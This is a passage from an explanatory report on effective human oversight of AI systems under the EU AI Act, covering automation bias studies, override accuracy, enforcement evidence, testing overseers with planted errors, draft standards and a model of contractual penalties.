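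Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a discriminatory AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a fair AI, which ignored both. The researchers told them which AI they had.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

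The discriminatory AI still changed the results, so a person can reject most of a system's advice and yet be influenced by its bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair AI removed the difference between women and men but did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with an AI as without one.

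Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whether or not it discriminated. An HR professional who rejected advice because it was based on gender could therefore lose money. Employers may create the same conflict if they reward recruiters for results that a discriminatory system predicts well.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter with full authority to override a ranking may therefore leave it alone because she thinks her employer would prefer that, even if nobody has threatened her.

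EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, but it may underestimate what a good recruiter can contribute, because the professionals had only the information given to the AI, such as age, education and an interview score. In practice, a recruiter can read a whole CV or phone the applicant, and may find something the software missed.

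### When overriding adds errors

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer corrects 40 of the wrong outputs but also makes 5% of the 900 correct ones wrong, which adds 45 errors. With the 60 errors left uncorrected, the total rises from 100 to 105.

The overseer in this example corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and leaves 95% of the right ones alone. Right outputs are much more common than wrong ones, so changing even 5% of them can add more errors than the overseer corrects. At these rates, overriding reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than one case in nine. If the system improves until just 20 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same overseer corrects eight errors and spoils 49 right outputs, so the total rises from 20 to 61.

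People did much better in the knee study. The AI was wrong in about 91 of every 1,000 readings, according to the published percentages, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 61 of those 91.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Invented example | Knee study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs from the system | 100 | 91 |
| Wrong outputs that people corrected | 40 | 61 |
| Right outputs that people spoiled | 45 | 6 |
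| Errors at the end | 105 | 36 |

The clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either the AI alone (about 91%) or the clinicians alone (87.2%). Even the sports medicine specialists improved, from 96.5% without the AI to 98.2% with it. The clinicians could look at the scan themselves and recognise the AI's errors, and they were also given its confidence level.

Predicting crime is harder, and overrides have a poor record there. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) examined 21 studies of eight tools that rate offenders' risk. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher rating than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Among people whose ratings staff had changed, the original ratings scored 0.674 and the changed ones 0.593. The overrides removed almost half of the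 tools' advantage over chance.

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, a study of a tool used in Ontario, also found that ratings predicted reoffending less well after professionals had adjusted them. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, which covered people under supervision in the United States, found that overrides did not improve prediction either.

These studies may make overrides look somewhat worse than they are. If an officer raises a person's rating and the person is then supervised more closely, the supervision may prevent a crime, and the override will be counted as a mistake because no crime occurred. Without evidence on what happened after each change, this possibility is not enough to dismiss the finding that overrides reduced accuracy, but it is a reason to treat the size of the reduction as approximate.

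Still, one reason not to treat such a rating as final is that models with similar overall accuracy can rate the same prisoner differently, as Singh and Castillo explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). In their experiments with data from Catalan prisons, the models' ratings differed much less than they could have in theory. But where the ratings do differ, a prisoner's rating depends partly on which model the prison uses.

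#### If the system is much better than the overseer

Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly, while a doctor working alone gets only 50 right. If the doctor replaced all of the system's diagnoses with their own, 30 fewer patients in every 100 would be diagnosed correctly.

This is a serious argument against encouraging doctors to trust their own judgement whenever they disagree with the system. But the doctors and the system worked separately, so the comparison does not test oversight. A doctor who saw the system's diagnoses might recognise some of the 20 that were wrong, which may be much easier than solving every case from scratch.

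An overseer can also contribute without being more accurate than the system on average, because having information that the system lacks can matter more. For example, if the software has mixed up two patients' blood tests, a nurse who took the samples may spot the mistake at once.

#### Some errors matter more than others

The total number of errors can also be misleading. Suppose, in the invented example, that each of the 100 wrong outputs tells an urgent patient to wait. The nurse correctly moves 40 of these patients forward, but also moves forward 45 patients who could have waited. Errors rise from 100 to 105, but the number of urgent patients left waiting falls from 100 to 60. Most hospitals would accept that trade-off, unless moving the 45 forward delays the patients who are really urgent.

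The power to raise a VioGén score is justified for a similar reason, because failing to protect a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe. In hiring, removing a qualified applicant from the shortlist may deprive that person of a job, which is more serious than spending an hour interviewing an unsuitable applicant from far down the ranking. An employer could reasonably let recruiters add people freely but ask a second person to check removals.

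### Do language models make oversight harder?

Most of the experiments above used systems that produce a rating or a yes-or-no answer. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, which might make it more persuasive. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

A study by Leon and colleagues, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), comes close to testing how well people override a system. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from positive to negative and only 2.59% from negative to positive. In the five most important areas, 10.16% changed from positive to negative. Leon and colleagues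 concluded that the surgeons had too readily accepted reasoning that was plausible but wrong.

The surgeons were marking answers rather than treating patients, and they revised their ratings only after seeing what experts thought, so without that help they might never have noticed the errors. The study also did not include a system that gave the same wrong answers without the fluent reasoning, so it cannot show that the language made the difference. One of the models was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long overtaken. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for an overseer to spot.

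Errors in earlier chatbots' answers were easier to spot. According to the Parliament Magazine article, millions of users easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. Human oversight worked in those cases, but often because people already knew the answer. A recruiter who asks a model to summarise 300 CVs does so to avoid reading them, and she won't notice that a summary has omitted a qualification unless she opens the CV.

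### What might improve people's overrides?

One promising approach is to let people form their own view before they see the system's output. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison, then saw the software's estimate and could revise their prediction. Their predictions moved towards the software's and became slightly more accurate. This was true of both paid online participants and the students and professionals, who did better overall.

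The experiment does not prove that predicting first caused the improvement, and the participants' choices had no consequences for real prisoners. But the method does record what a person thought before seeing the output. An employer could use it for a sample of applications, since having recruiters assess every CV first would remove most of the reason for buying the software.

Another approach is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead. In the knee study, the AI helped most when its confidence was high. At some lower confidence levels, clinicians did worse with its suggestion than without it. The researchers calculated from the clinicians' existing answers that withholding the suggestions more likely to mislead than to correct would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not run a new test. Fewer suggestions would also mean less help, so a clinic would have to check that accuracy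 improved.

Overseers also need to find out whether they were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. In medicine, an operation may eventually show whether the ligament was torn. Recruiters mainly see how the people they hire turn out. If a recruiter hires the applicant ranked 212th and the person does badly, the company can see the mistake, but it is unlikely to find out if she follows the ranking and rejects an excellent applicant.

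An employer that learns only from such cases will conclude that overriding is riskier than it really is. It could get a fairer comparison by having recruiters interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants alongside the top ten, without telling the recruiters which applicants were ranked low. Some of the low-ranked applicants would turn out to be good, and their number would show how often the ranking misses good candidates.

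## Can the duty of effective oversight be enforced, and against whom?

Authorities can enforce the duty against both the provider and the deployer, but bad working conditions are much easier to prove than bad judgement. For example, an inspector can show that a recruiter had twenty seconds for each application far more easily than that she agreed with the system's ranking because of automation bias. The Act mentions this bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes.

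### Do deployers share the duty?

Laux and Ruschemeier describe a "tense asymmetry". The Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation.

One proposed solution is to interpret the competence, training and support required by Article 26(2) as covering the abilities listed in Article 14. Employers would then share the duty to the extent that they control the causes.

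The text supports them up to a point. Overseers must be competent for some task, and Article 14 describes that task. But Article 14(4) regulates how the provider supplies the system, and the legislature rewrote the deployer's duties several times without mentioning automation bias there. Courts are also reluctant to uphold a fine for breaching a duty that a company could only infer. The reading is most convincing for training, since a recruiter who has never heard of automation bias has hardly been trained to oversee a ranking. An authority barely needs the reading for workload, because an employer that allows twenty seconds per application has failed to give "support" in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not the time pressure causes automation bias.

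A more direct route is Article 26(1), which already obliges the employer to take measures to provide yearly training on automation bias if the vendor's manual requires it.

A provider could argue that a warning is enough, whether or not anyone takes it in, because Article 14(4)(b) only requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without checking. That seems right, but the provider cannot be held responsible for working conditions it has never seen. A workable division would be for the provider to test its software with recruiters who have, say, three minutes per CV, and to state that figure in the manual. An employer that allows twenty seconds could then no longer blame the interface.

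### Why is automation bias hard to prove?

Suppose a recruiter rejects a well-qualified applicant whom the software ranked 212th. She may have trusted the ranking, misread the CV or had a different view of the job, and the decision alone doesn't show which. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and that re-enacting an oversight process as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much.

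Suppose recruiters who never see the software's ranking overlook 20% of qualified applicants, while colleagues who do see it assess 40 qualified applicants whom the software has wrongly placed near the bottom. If the ranking had no influence, these colleagues would overlook about eight. If they overlook 20, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A single overlooked applicant would prove almost nothing, because recruiters also miss one in five without the ranking.

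Awareness is a further problem because it is a mental state. Courts regularly infer mental states, such as intent, from conduct, but whether someone shows automation bias is not a reliable sign of whether they are aware of it. The clinicians in the knee study had been warned about the AI's mistakes and still followed many of them, while a recruiter who knows nothing about automation bias may check every CV out of habit. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to raise awareness. It would be weak evidence, since even good training reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

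Psychologists have a standard test for some unconscious attitudes, the Implicit Association Test, but they dispute how well it predicts behaviour. It also measures mental associations, whereas automation bias mainly involves attention. No comparable test for automation bias is established in court.

Often nobody knows the right answer, for example when judging whether a shortlist was fair. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. If 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants meet a job's requirements, an employer cannot both shortlist equal shares of each group and shortlist exactly those who qualify. They warn that without testable standards, a company can defend almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

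### What evidence can an authority use?

An authority can enforce much of Article 26(2) without proving bias, because the provision concerns whom the deployer appoints and how it equips them. Shift plans, performance targets, training records and approval rules are relevant evidence. Bauer objects that procedure is a poor proxy for a real ability to override, which nobody can see in the output. He is right that good records do not prove this ability, since a recruiter with a training certificate may still be unable to spot a wrong ranking. Records are much stronger evidence when they show that oversight is inadequate. For example, a written target of 180 applications an hour leaves twenty seconds for each, and training cannot make up for such a lack of time.

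| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System logs | What the software produced, and when | Whether anyone considered it |
| Time stamps | That a recruiter approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, or one every three seconds | Whether a slower recruiter was thinking or making coffee |
| Override records | How often, and in which cases, people departed from the output | Whether the outputs they accepted were right |
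| Recorded reasons | What the recruiter claims to have considered | Whether she found the reason before or after she decided |
| Tests with planted errors | How many known errors overseers catch | Whether they are as careful on an ordinary day |
| Expert testimony | Whether the working conditions make bias likely | Whether bias caused one particular decision |

The Act guarantees only some of this evidence. High-risk systems must log events automatically, but the logs may no longer exist if an applicant complains after the six-month minimum retention period. The general logging duty also does not expressly require a record of why a person accepted an output, so an employer can comply with it without recording its recruiters' reasoning.

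Records of individual recruiters raise privacy problems, because time stamps and override rates are personal data about employees. In Germany, the works council has a say in introducing software that can monitor staff. An authority often doesn't need names, because if a whole department approves rankings in three seconds, the organisation is probably at fault.

An authority can judge oversight much better by combining several kinds of evidence. Suppose recruiters accept 99% of the rankings, and the authority has an experienced colleague from another department reassess a random sample without seeing the scores. If the colleague disagrees with one ranking in ten, the recruiters may be overlooking problems. This is much more likely if the recruiters also spent only three seconds on each ranking.

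Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony currently the most practical way to prove automation bias. A psychologist could use the warnings, workload and time stamps to assess whether people working under these conditions would notice errors. They add that the CJEU relies heavily on the parties for facts. In earlier disputes involving uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. However, national courts will do most of the fact-finding in these cases, and they can appoint their own experts.

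### What makes oversight effective?

The Act requires effective oversight without defining it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition based on the aim of reducing risk. In their view, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *causal power*: she can change the output or its effects;
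- *epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it;
- *self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. A recruiter who has twenty seconds per application may lack the knowledge to recognise an unfair ranking, and if so, she is not morally responsible for letting it through. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility, but her lack of knowledge is still a good argument against an employer that wants to blame her.

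They find counterparts to the first three conditions in Articles 14 and 26(2), but hardly any to fitting intentions. This gap matters in hiring, where an HR manager who must both invite the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness has two jobs that can conflict. If her bonus depends only on the first, she has little reason to do the second. Employers can reduce the conflict by giving the jobs to different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely, mainly by making the work meaningful and satisfying.

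The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that people can act independently of a system only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation for overriding it. This is close to the phrase that the Commission deleted in 2021. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it gives a court a practical reason to read "authority" in Article 26(2) as more than access to an override button.

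Its examples show how organisations take that authority away. In some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the profiling tool because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare claims between 2016 and 2019 and sent people debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets favoured volume over accuracy. An inspector who looks only for a ban on overrides would miss the pressure created by such targets.

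### How can a deployer test its overseers?

Having people judge a sample of cases before they see the output is also the most direct test of automation bias. The employer can then count how often a recruiter abandons a correct judgement after seeing a wrong ranking. If she was right and the ranking was wrong in 50 cases, and she changed her mind in 15 of them, the rate is 30%.

To make that calculation, the employer must know which rankings are wrong, and the easiest way is to plant the errors itself. It can write fictional applications, rank some of them wrongly and mix them with correctly ranked ones in a test copy of the software, so that no real applicant loses a place. The test needs correct rankings too, because otherwise a recruiter who rejected every ranking would get full marks. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular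 exercises of this kind, with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond, provided that the exercises do not harm anyone or impair people's work.

Small tests can mislead. A team that catches seven of ten planted errors might catch from about 35% to 93% of such errors overall (a 95% confidence interval). With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the employer thought of planting, and people who know they are being watched tend to be more careful.

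Employers can calculate the time available for each case before they buy the software. Reading 300 applications for five minutes each takes 25 hours. A recruiter with only five hours can spend one minute on each application or five minutes on 60 of them. If she reads only 60, nobody reviews the other 240, and the employer has to consider whether the software is making those decisions alone, which data protection law may forbid. The EDPS checklist includes setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving overseers no other tasks during oversight.

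The same checklist includes recording and analysing every override. If organisations record nothing else, agreeing with the system takes less effort than overriding it. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but fear that people who must file a report after each override will leave some wrong outputs uncorrected. An employer can correct this by also asking recruiters for a reason in a random tenth of the cases where they agree with the system. The reason should refer to something in the CV, since "the score is high" only repeats the output.

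Other items on the checklist concern the organisation rather than the individual. Overseers should be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal", and more than one person should independently check decisions with serious effects. The EDPS also suggests testing people's decisions without the system from time to time, to see whether they are losing the skill they need to question it. It wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance. It also warns that a system which needs frequent correction is not ready for use, however good its overseers are.

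Langer and colleagues argue that checklists cost little but ineffective oversight may pass them, while experiments measure whether oversight works but require time, money and expertise in psychology. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and a software update or a change of staff may make them obsolete. The researchers suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if it remains unclear whether the oversight works. Small employers will struggle to do even this. Vendors could help by supplying test cases with known errors, which they would need to build only once for all their customers.

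Testing also creates evidence against the employer. If the employer learns that its recruiters catch three planted errors in ten and changes nothing, an authority can cite the test results instead of speculating about automation bias. A legal department may therefore prefer not to test, but that would be short-sighted, because authorities must consider the measures a company has taken when they set a fine. An employer that finds a problem and fixes it can cite the fix at that stage.

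### The standard is still a draft

A harmonised standard could make these expectations more definite. The European standards bodies have drafted one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In December 2025, the plan was still to cover logging, transparency and oversight in a single standard.

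The draft distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. According to the table of contents published by DIN, it has separate clauses on reaction time, overload, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of it. There is also a clause on oversight measures that the provider leaves to the deployer.

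The oversight standard is still a draft, so it does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. Even once it does, employers will benefit only indirectly. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For high-risk systems, Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to the technical requirements, such as Article 14. It does not cover deployers' duties under Article 26, although Sterz and colleagues assumed that deployers would enjoy the presumption too. An employer that buys conforming software could still give its recruiters too little time to oversee it.

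Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. This would avoid the problem of a fixed checklist based on the psychology of 2026 becoming outdated, but it would leave a small employer unsure which of several conflicting studies to follow. A list of specific measures that psychologists revise every few years would be easier to apply and enforce.

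For deployers, the Commission's planned guidelines on Article 26 will matter more than the standard. Some national authorities have already issued their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the standards are ready, and planned to update the recommendations after the Omnibus.

### Could contractual penalties keep oversight effective?

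Where authorities cannot see whether oversight works, a contract might give firms a reason to make it work. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large a sum courts would let a firm promise to pay its client if the firm's oversight fails. These contractual penalties are separate from fines under the Act.

The firm has to promise more when the client can prove fewer failures. Failures are harder to prove if the AI that checks the work shares an underlying model with the AI that produced it, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. In Bauer's notation, the firm must promise 1/(θ₀(1 − ξκ)) times the loss, where θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure when the two systems share no mistakes, and ξκ is the fraction by which shared mistakes reduce that chance. If θ₀ is 0.85 and ξκ is 0.4, the client can prove 51% of failures, and the firm must promise 1.96 times the loss.

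Whether a court would enforce such a promise depends on three assumptions:

- A court enforces the full sum if it recognises a legitimate interest in preserving human skill, and otherwise only the client's actual loss.
- It recognises that interest only if promises of this kind, at the multiple the market expects courts to enforce, really distinguish firms with skilled overseers from firms without them.
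- Cases differ in the multiple they require.

The market's expectation therefore influences the law in turn. If the market expects courts to enforce a multiple *m*, the next expected multiple is 1 + λF(*m*), where F(*m*) is the share of cases for which *m* is enough and λ is the most that courts will add to plain compensation. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England because English courts accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one. A multiple of 2 is enough in 46% of his cases, so if the market expects 2, the expectation rises to 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38 and keeps rising until it reaches 4. A multiple of 1.6 is enough in fewer than 8% of cases, so if the market expects 1.6, the expectation falls to about 1.2 and then to 1.

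The tipping point in England is 1.77. Above it, courts end up enforcing up to four times the loss, and clients can recognise firms with real oversight by their promises. Below it, courts enforce only compensation, and clients cannot tell from a promise whether a firm's oversight is real. For contracts negotiated between German businesses, the model gives a maximum of 25 and a tipping point of 1.53. It predicts that courts in the United States and Austria will end up enforcing only compensation.

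A firm's promise also depends on having enough capital and insurance behind it. In Bauer's model, if these cover only 1.5 times the value of a contract, English courts find no effective promise to protect and award compensation instead. The higher multiple returns after one period of such low cover, but not after three or more, even if the insurance is restored. Bauer applies this to the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026, although the model's periods do not correspond to a fixed number of months.

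These figures are less precise than they look. Bauer calibrated the inputs instead of estimating them from data, and other plausible inputs put the English tipping point anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. The English maximum comes from a dispute about interest on a loan, which had nothing to do with human skill. No court is known to have recognised an interest in preserving human skill, and a single judgment rejecting it would leave plain compensation as the only outcome in the country where the judgment was given. Firms might also avoid the problem by drafting the promise as a price adjustment, which English courts do not review as a penalty. The computer check of part of the mathematics does not make the legal assumptions any more likely to hold.

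The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, with no employee who might fear blame. A firm that owes four times the loss after a failure could give its overseers more time and training, or it could discipline them for every override that turns out badly. The model does not determine which it would choose.
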